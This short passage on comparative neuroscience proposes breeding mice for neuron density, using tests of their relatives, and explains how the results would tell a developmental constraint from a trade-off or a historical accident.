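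A breeding experiment could separate the explanations better than more comparisons between species. Researchers have already bred guppies for larger and smaller brains, and the larger brains had more neurons. A similar experiment could breed mice for neuron density, although measuring density requires grinding up the brain, so breeders would have to choose animals by testing their relatives. If density hardly changed over many generations, that would point to a constraint. If it rose but the mice ate more, learned less or had smaller litters, a trade-off would be the better explanation. If mice with denser neurons thrived even when food was scarce, that would be the strongest evidence for an accident of history, although the result might not apply to brains much larger than a mouse's, which weighs less than half a gram.
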